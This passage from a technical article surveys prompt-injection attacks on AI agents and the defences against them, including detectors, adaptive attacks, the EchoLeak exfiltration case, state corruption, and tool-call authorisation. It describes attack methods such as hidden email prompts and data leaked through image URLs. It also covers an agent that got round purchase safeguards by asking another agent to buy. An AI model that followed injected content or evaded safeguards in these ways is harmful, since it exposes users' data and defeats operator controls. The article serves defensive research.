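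On 1,000 ordinary emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, the judge alone wrongly flagged 5%, and the four detectors together flagged 10%. The two tests may have used different thresholds, so the comparison is approximate, but adding the other detectors seems to have doubled the false alarms to catch another 0.4% of the attacks.

Participants had written many of the replayed emails for levels without a judge, so the replay doesn't show that the judge is sufficient by itself. About a third of the teams that did target the judge succeeded in the scenario above. The extra detectors therefore add little protection against attacks written for other defences, but more against people who keep trying to beat this defence.

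In the contest, emails that looked innocent enough to pass the detectors also seemed less effective against the assistant, a form of protection that multiplying miss rates doesn't capture. About 19% of flagged emails made the assistant call its sending tool, compared with 4% of unflagged ones. The true difference is probably smaller, because some unflagged emails were only probes that participants sent to learn how the defences behaved.

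### Are two firewalls enough?

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two language-model filters placed between an agent and its tools. The Sanitizer rewrites each tool result without any injection it finds. The Minimizer works in the other direction and removes data from a tool call that the user's task doesn't need. The results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo were:

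| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack on its own, so adding the Minimizer gave no extra protection and made the agent worse at its job. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think this happened because the benchmarks are too weak, not because one good filter is enough. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports no successful attacks on AgentDojo, with a quite different defence, so a score of zero there no longer distinguishes one good defence from another.

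Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found scoring errors in the benchmarks. Some of AgentDojo's injections overwrote information that the agent needed, so it failed the task even if it ignored the attack. Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from about 70% to 9.25%. Comparisons of defences on the original version would therefore mostly have measured the effect of the added tools.

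They then attacked the Sanitizer in three steps on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next step only when the previous one failed. The benchmark's existing attacks never succeeded. Injections disguised as harmless metadata succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A language model with information about the defence revised its injections over ten rounds and succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. The same procedure succeeded 75.5% of the time against PromptArmor, the prompted model that finds and removes injections.

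The Sanitizer was clearly the better of the two, but a 30% attack success rate is far too high for an agent that can send money or private files. That rate also strengthens the case for the Minimizer, which limits what leaves the system and so could stop some of the injections that get through. The main results of the three-step test cover the Sanitizer alone, so they don't show how much the Minimizer would have helped.

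### Attackers who revise their attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises to target a particular defence. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. The researchers tested each defence separately, choosing whichever methods seemed most promising from gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, an automated search in which a language model proposed changes, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

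Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting and repeating the user's request had held the success rate of attacks from a fixed list to as little as 1%, but the automated search raised it above 95% for both. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Among the detectors, Protect AI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor each let through more than 90% of attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%. In a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

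These figures show whether a determined attacker can beat a defence, but not how hard it is. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the detectors, they also gave the search the detector's score after each attempt. Someone who emails a company's agent normally gets no score and may not learn whether the message arrived.

The usual reply is that filters still stop untargeted attacks and make targeted ones harder. Nasr and colleagues accept the first part, describing detectors as useful but limited. A few dozen templates accounted for nearly all the injections found on the open web, which also supports it. In the LLMail-Inject contest, teams that got past Prompt Shield needed 89 attempts on average, while those that got past the judge needed 506. The numbers varied enormously between teams, so a few very persistent ones account for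 much of both averages. Still, a company has far more chances to notice an attack that takes several hundred suspicious emails than one that takes a handful.

An extra layer adds less work for an attacker who can practise in private. Anyone can download an open detector and test messages against it, so a company that relies on one may not see the failed attempts. A private judge prompt or a detector trained on the company's own mail is harder to rehearse against, although an attack prepared on a similar detector may still work.

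Nasr and colleagues write that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the problem, and that their attacks still worked against combinations. They give no success rate for a particular combination with this claim, so it doesn't conflict with the contest's finding that stacking halved the number of successful teams. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *STACK* that layered safeguards against misuse can hold up well against standard attacks but do much worse against attacks designed for the whole pipeline.

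### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per message can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each message has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 messages succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan, in which strong attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The gap is probably because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. The attacker succeeds quickly in the easy ones and keeps failing in the rest, so later attempts succeed less often than earlier ones.

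Shared difficulty therefore helps the defender here, although between detectors it mostly helps the attacker. The remaining risk is large. A chain can reduce it by limiting how many messages a new sender may submit and by quarantining everything from a sender after several of their messages have been blocked, but an attacker can change addresses.

### Screening for a model that already resists

Recent models resist many injections without any help, so the question for a developer is what screening adds to them. Anthropic's published tests include runs with and without its safeguards:

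| Model and test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser, each attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.5, browser, original safeguards | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Opus 4.5, browser, improved safeguards | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, at least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The Opus 4.8 figures come from its May 2026 system card, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports. They apply to the model with extended thinking on. With thinking off and the safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and let it combine techniques known to work. The rows come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

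The two Opus 4.5 rows are the most informative because only the safeguards changed, not the model or the attacker. The original safeguards stopped about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the improved ones stopped more than four in five. Anthropic found the same pattern with three other models, so a developer can learn little from a "with safeguards" figure without knowing which safeguards were used and how recent they are. The figures also don't separate the effect of inbound screening from that of anything else the safeguards include.

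The Opus 4.6 row shows that safeguards help less when an attacker can keep trying. A single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat, and after 200 attempts the attacker had usually succeeded even with safeguards on. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. A developer therefore needs figures for the kind of agent she is building.

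Later results leave less room for improvement. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Like the zeros on AgentDojo, the browser result can't show what another layer would add, because there were no successful attacks left to stop.

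As the model gets better at resisting attacks, a detector prevents less harm but raises just as many false alarms. In the office inbox, the detector caught 9.5 attacks and raised about 100 false alarms. If the model would have followed 30% of those attacks, the detector prevents 2.85 successful ones, or one for every 35 false alarms. At 1%, it prevents one for every 1,050. The ratio at 1% could be worse in practice, because an attack subtle enough to get past a strong model may also get past a similar model used as the detector. With a strong model, it may be better for the detector to label suspicious messages and restrict the agent's tools than to block the mail.

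## What gets past a working chain, and what has to stand behind it?

An agent can carry out an attack even when every stage of its chain works as the developer intended. The hostile content may arrive by a route the chain doesn't screen, the stages may read it and find nothing wrong, or it may become dangerous only after they have passed it. Better screening fixes some of these failures. For the rest, the agent needs controls that work even when an attack goes undetected.

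### Content that never crosses the chain

channel-guard runs at `before_dispatch`, so it scores a chat message once, before the agent starts work. Web pages, files and tool results that the agent collects later don't pass through that hook, and neither do notes that it reads back from its memory. The plug-in covers one way into the context, and most agents have several.

Developers can also overlook routes they built themselves. The security company Rapid7 describes a case in AgenticMail, software that gives AI agents email addresses and phone numbers. One of its handlers for incoming mail verified that the sender was the agent's operator, but two others in the same repository did not. In the worse of those two, any outside email that reached a particular inbox made the program resume the operator's Claude Code session with permission checks switched off. The program also copied the email's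 sender, subject and preview into the prompt. A stranger could therefore write to an agent that could run commands and edit files freely.

Memory and background files are harder to cover because the agent may read them long after the original message arrived. Zhao and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of this problem in OpenClaw. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* found that background runs could silently contaminate the agent's memory, and *Trojan's Whisper* showed that attackers could plant guidance in background files that users don't see.

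A chain can also miss an injection if it reads only part of a message. The defence that Zhao and colleagues built for OpenClaw inspects tool results, but it only samples passages from the beginning, middle and end of long ones, so it misses any injection that falls between the samples.

Developers can look for such gaps with a method from *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026), which put a unique marker everywhere a benchmark let an outsider write, replayed the agent's recorded tool calls, and searched the results for the markers. A developer could put different harmless markers in a test email, a web page, a calendar event and a file name, then have the agent do ordinary work. Any marker that appears in the model's context but not in the chain's log came in by an unscreened route.

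### EchoLeak: an email that read like ordinary business

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. They called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. Aim Labs published the details on 11 June.

Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chats and adding them to its context. The attacker's email could stay in the mailbox until an employee asked a question that made Copilot retrieve it. The email then caused Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address in its answer. When the employee's browser displayed the answer, it automatically requested an image from that address, which delivered the information to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

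Aim's own account, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, and a later case study, Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe four protections that failed:

| Protection | What it should have done | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep the email from the model | The email seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
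| Link filter | Remove outside links from Copilot's answers | It recognised one way of writing links in Markdown but missed another |
| Content security policy | Let the browser load images only from approved domains | A Microsoft Teams address on the approved list would fetch content from other sites |
| Source references | Show the employee which documents Copilot had used | The email asked its reader not to mention it |

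The classifier's failure is the hardest to repair. An email that asks its recipient to collect some project files looks like a lot of legitimate mail, and Ravia considers it inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect. The link filter and the content security policy had ordinary bugs. A developer can permanently fix the link filter by parsing the Markdown and checking every address the parser extracts, however the author wrote the link. The classifier has no comparable fix, because an attacker can always try another wording.

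Reddy and Gujral think a hard separation between outside and internal content could have blocked EchoLeak. They suggest, among other things, putting outside text between tags and telling the model to treat it as non-authoritative. This is spotlighting with delimiters, which stopped only some of the attacks in Yu and colleagues' tests. Keeping outside mail out of any session that contains internal documents would be a hard separation. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications, though with these restrictions Copilot ignores some relevant mail.

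Microsoft found no customers affected by EchoLeak, so the only known leaks are the researchers' demonstrations. The case is good evidence that several protections can fail in succession in a major product, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Gruss, of Aim, told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points and that a lasting fix would require a fundamental redesign of how agents work. Aim sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has an interest in the first claim, but no filter could provide the redesign described in the second.

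### Content that becomes dangerous after screening

An agent can also make harmless-looking content dangerous by processing it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that in a 2026 test, the security company Salt Labs connected Manus, a general-purpose agent, to a Gmail account and sent it an email with a hidden prompt. Manus identified the prompt as malicious and warned the user, but according to Salt Labs, it had already started to follow the instructions when a security mechanism interrupted it.

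The researchers then sent a small test program in an unusual encoding. Manus tried to decode the text to display the email, and the decoding step ran the program on the server. Manus warned the user only after the code had run. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

Checking the text the agent reads might not have prevented this, because the agent made the dangerous change itself. A chain can treat the output of every decoder as new outside content and screen it again, but that would have been too late here. The decoder should be unable to execute what it decodes. Any code the agent needs to run for other reasons should run in a sandbox (an isolated environment) without passwords or network access. The same protection is needed against the malicious packages in LivePI.

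### False claims without instructions

Suppose a user asks an agent to order rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant on a delivery platform. The highest-rated restaurant has a 4.5, and the attacker's has a 3.9. Restaurants write their own tags, and the attacker uses his to claim a rating of 4.9. If the agent relies on that claim, it orders from him. A detector that looks for instructions finds none in the tags, and the order passes a check against the user's request.

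This example comes from Kariyappa and colleagues, who call the attack state corruption because it changes the agent's picture of the world. Their defence, PIPES, screens each tool result before the agent reads it. It divides the result into units, such as a field, a product review or an email, and records who controls each unit and what kind of information it should contain. A language model then flags any unit that goes beyond its expected content or contradicts a more trusted source. The restaurant's tags do both, since they go beyond describing its food and contradict the platform's own rating.

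An email can be about almost anything, so PIPES bases its expectations for open-ended content on what the agent was doing. If the agent opened the inbox to find a login code from GitHub, the expected content is a code sent by GitHub. In the experiments, PIPES removed each flagged unit entirely.

Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES with 135 attacks on VitaBench, which simulates delivery orders, in-store services and travel bookings, and 60 on AgentDyn, which has open-ended shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. An attacking model could revise each attack up to ten times, and after each failure it could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. These are averages over the three domains of each benchmark:

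| Defence | VitaBench attack success, Gemma 4 31B | VitaBench attack success, GPT-5.6 Luna | AgentDyn attack success, Gemma 4 31B | AgentDyn tasks completed without an attack, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 36.5% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| Model checks each tool call | 38.6% | 28.0% | 3.3% | 80.0% |
| PromptArmor | 19.1% | 14.8% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| DRIFT | 17.9% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 81.7% |
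| PIPES | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 100% |

DRIFT plans the task with as few permissions as possible, removes suspected injections, and checks each tool call against the plan. PIPES cut average attack success from 84.7% to 2.3% for Gemma and from 21.6% to 1.1% for Luna across all six domains.

The tool-call check stopped nearly all the AgentDyn attacks on Gemma, but on VitaBench it prevented only about a quarter of the attacks that would have succeeded against Luna. This is probably because many VitaBench attacks lead to the kind of action the user wanted but with a wrong detail, such as an order from the wrong restaurant. A model that checks the order against the conversation relies on the same false information as the agent.

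PIPES may be less effective than it looks in these results. The attacker ran on the same Gemma model as PIPES, and a stronger attacker might do better. Each AgentDyn domain had only 20 attacks, and every attack changed a single part of one tool result. PIPES also needs an accurate description of what each field should contain. Kariyappa and colleagues prepared these descriptions in advance.

PIPES checks whether a source has the authority to make a claim, not whether the claim is true. A false value passes if it fits the field, comes from the expected source and doesn't contradict a more trusted source. For example, someone using a supplier's real mailbox could falsely write that the supplier's bank account has changed. Because the supplier is the normal source for that information, the claim fails only if the system ranks the company's own payment records above the supplier's emails.

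### Images and split messages

A chain that screens only text cannot score words in a picture, but many models can read a scanned invoice or a screenshot directly, including any instructions in it. The chain can extract the words with optical character recognition (OCR) and pass them to the detector, though OCR may miss faint or distorted text that the model can read. OCR should also run on the picture at the size the model will receive, because resizing can change which words are legible.

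For scanned invoices, giving the agent only the extracted fields and keeping the image for a person is safer. That doesn't work when the image itself matters, as when a customer sends a photograph of a broken chair. The chain should then label the image as outside content, and the agent should have fewer tools while handling it.

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. One email might introduce the supplier's new accountant, and another, a week later, might ask for the invoices to go to her. Each is harmless by itself. A detector at `before_agent_run` can read the conversation history and might connect the two, but only if both are in the same conversation. Scoring longer histories also takes more time and gives the detector more harmless text that it could flag by mistake.

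There is little evidence about how often split attacks succeed. Each LivePI case used one surface, and Kariyappa and colleagues leave coordinated attacks through several sources to future work. Low attack success rates from these benchmarks therefore don't extend to an attacker who can write to the agent repeatedly.

### Authorising each tool call

In the running example, the email persuades the agent to propose sending three invoices. Tool-call authorisation can stop this with fixed rules, whatever led to the proposal:

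```
function authorise(call, session):
    if call.tool not in session.allowed_tools:
        return "block"
    if call.tool == "send_email":
        for recipient in call.recipients:
            if recipient not in known_contacts:
                return "review"
            for invoice in call.attached_invoices:
                if invoice.supplier != recipient.company:
                    return "review"
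    return "allow"
```

If the attacker asks for the invoices to go to an unfamiliar address, the first test on recipients sends the call to a person. But an attacker who controls the supplier's real mailbox could have them sent to that address, which is a known contact. The second test covers this case, because the supplier has no reason to receive other companies' invoices.

The main drawback is the work of writing and maintaining such rules. Email is fairly easy because a message has named recipients and attachments. A shell is much harder because many different commands can have the same effect, so its rules end up matching dangerous patterns. Those patterns have the same weakness as patterns in a detector, and the set Yang tested missed many more actions in an unfamiliar collection.

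Rules can also miss an action that the agent takes through another agent. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes an experiment that the security company Zenity presented in August 2026. OpenAI's Atlas browser agent had put a tablet in an Amazon shopping cart, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete it, and Rufus did. An authorisation rule for purchases therefore has to cover messages to any other agent that can make purchases.

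The necessary hooks are common by 2026. OpenClaw, Docker Agent and Hermes all let outside code inspect a tool call before it runs, but the operator has to supply rules that suit the business.

#### LivePI with a defence

Zhao and colleagues tested authorisation together with inbound screening. Their first layer searched the prompt for six families of injection patterns before the model read it. The second layer allowed each proposed tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person, based on the tool, its arguments, the first layer's findings and the session's history. For example, after the agent had accessed sensitive data, any tool that could send data elsewhere required review. If several rules applied, the strictest decision counted.

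The defence cut the number of successful attacks on the agent running GPT-5.3-Codex from 46 of 169 to none. Zhao and colleagues also ran 123 ordinary tasks from PinchBench, a benchmark for OpenClaw agents. The defence sent eight of the 899 tool calls in those tasks to review (0.89%) and blocked one (0.11%).

The researchers fitted the rules to the benchmark by adding seven to the built-in ones, covering the resources at risk in their tests, such as wallet files, firewall settings and email. They state that the result doesn't show general protection. They also counted a call as stopped if it went to a person for review, so the 0% figure assumes that the person would have refused every time.

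Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how either layer performed alone. Four of the 46 successful attacks used malicious packages, which a text filter can't detect, so the tool rules probably stopped them. For the other 42, the pattern search may have helped or been unnecessary.

How much the defence would interrupt users is also uncertain. Nine interrupted calls could affect at most nine of the 123 tasks, or about 7%. The seven special rules didn't cover many of the tools in PinchBench, so an agent that mostly handles email and private documents would probably stop for review more often. The researchers counted interruptions but didn't compare how many tasks the agent completed with and without the defence.

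### A reader without tools

The model that fills in the invoice schema described earlier reads outside text on behalf of the agent that acts. It has no tools, so an injection can make it return something false but can't make it send mail or run commands.

A free-form summary protects the acting agent much less than narrow fields do, because the reader may copy the injection into the summary. If the office manager only wants to read a summary, the code can show it to her without putting it in the acting agent's context.

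This design requires at least one extra model call and loses whatever doesn't fit the fields. Developers can build it with current tools, and it-huset's separate search agent is close to it, although that agent still has its own tools and returns text.

### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further by deciding the sequence of actions before processing any untrusted data. For the office manager's request, the plan might be:

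```
messages = search_mail(received = "this morning")
for message in messages:
    summary = reader.summarise(message)
    show_to_user(summary)
```

The model that writes the plan sees only the manager's request. An email can distort its own summary, but it can't add a step that sends invoices, because the program runs only the steps in the plan. This protection doesn't depend on detecting the injection.

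Outside data can still influence a step in the plan. If the manager asks the agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's email, the email determines where the report goes. CaMeL tracks where each value came from, so the program can check whether the value may go to a particular tool.

The design suits requests whose steps are clear in advance. A request like "Deal with this morning's messages" is harder, because what the agent should do depends on what the messages contain. Results for DRIFT give some idea of how much working from a plan can reduce task completion, though DRIFT is a different system and can revise its rules along the way. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, DRIFT lowered Gemma's completion rate from 96.7% to 81.7%. Since it also deletes suspected injections, planning may not account for the whole drop.

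To adopt CaMeL, a developer also has to replace the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each action after reading the last result. A plug-in at one hook can't provide the same guarantee. This is probably why tool rules and approval prompts are more common in agent products.

### Limiting what one agent combines

An email can steal data through an agent only if the agent has private data, reads the attacker's text and can send information out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and counts EchoLeak as another example. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model follows the injection.

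Meta's Agents Rule of Two turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent shouldn't work without supervision. The third property is broader than in Willison's version because it includes changes as well as leaks. That matters because an attack can cause harm without sending the attacker any private data. In another Zenity demonstration, for example, a web page made Atlas message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts.

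The mail agent in the running example has all three properties. A developer could split it into one agent that reads outside mail but can't send anything, and another that sends mail but reads only what employees write. The manager would then have to start each reply to a supplier herself, which removes part of the reason for having the agent.

Developers applying the rule can easily miss an outside connection. Copilot's answers could contain images, and the browser's request for an image was enough to carry data out. Copilot therefore had the third property, though it might have seemed to lack it because, according to Reddy and Gujral, it couldn't send email by itself. A developer can count an agent as unable to communicate only if the display blocks remote images and unapproved links.

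The rule takes almost no effort to check at the design stage, but nobody enforces it. In a Menlo survey quoted by TechRadar, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 33% to their web browsers. The figures don't show how many had given one agent both, but an agent with both would normally have all three properties.

### Human approval

Approval is the usual way to let an agent keep all three properties. OpenClaw and Claude Code already support it, and it requires less change to an existing agent than the other controls described here.

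Human approval works only if the person can tell what she is approving. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on Anthropic's browser agent in which the user approved a reasonable-looking plan to read emails and help with Google Drive, and the hijacked agent then shared her files under that approval. Each permission request should therefore cover one action and show the actual recipient and file names. Code should take those details from the tool call, because an explanation written by the agent may repeat the attacker's claims.

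Too many approval requests can also make approving a habit, as can happen with quarantined messages. Fixed rules should settle routine calls and leave the approver the unusual ones. Approval also can't help when the system doesn't treat something as an action. In EchoLeak, no approval prompt would have appeared before the leak, because the browser was only loading a picture.
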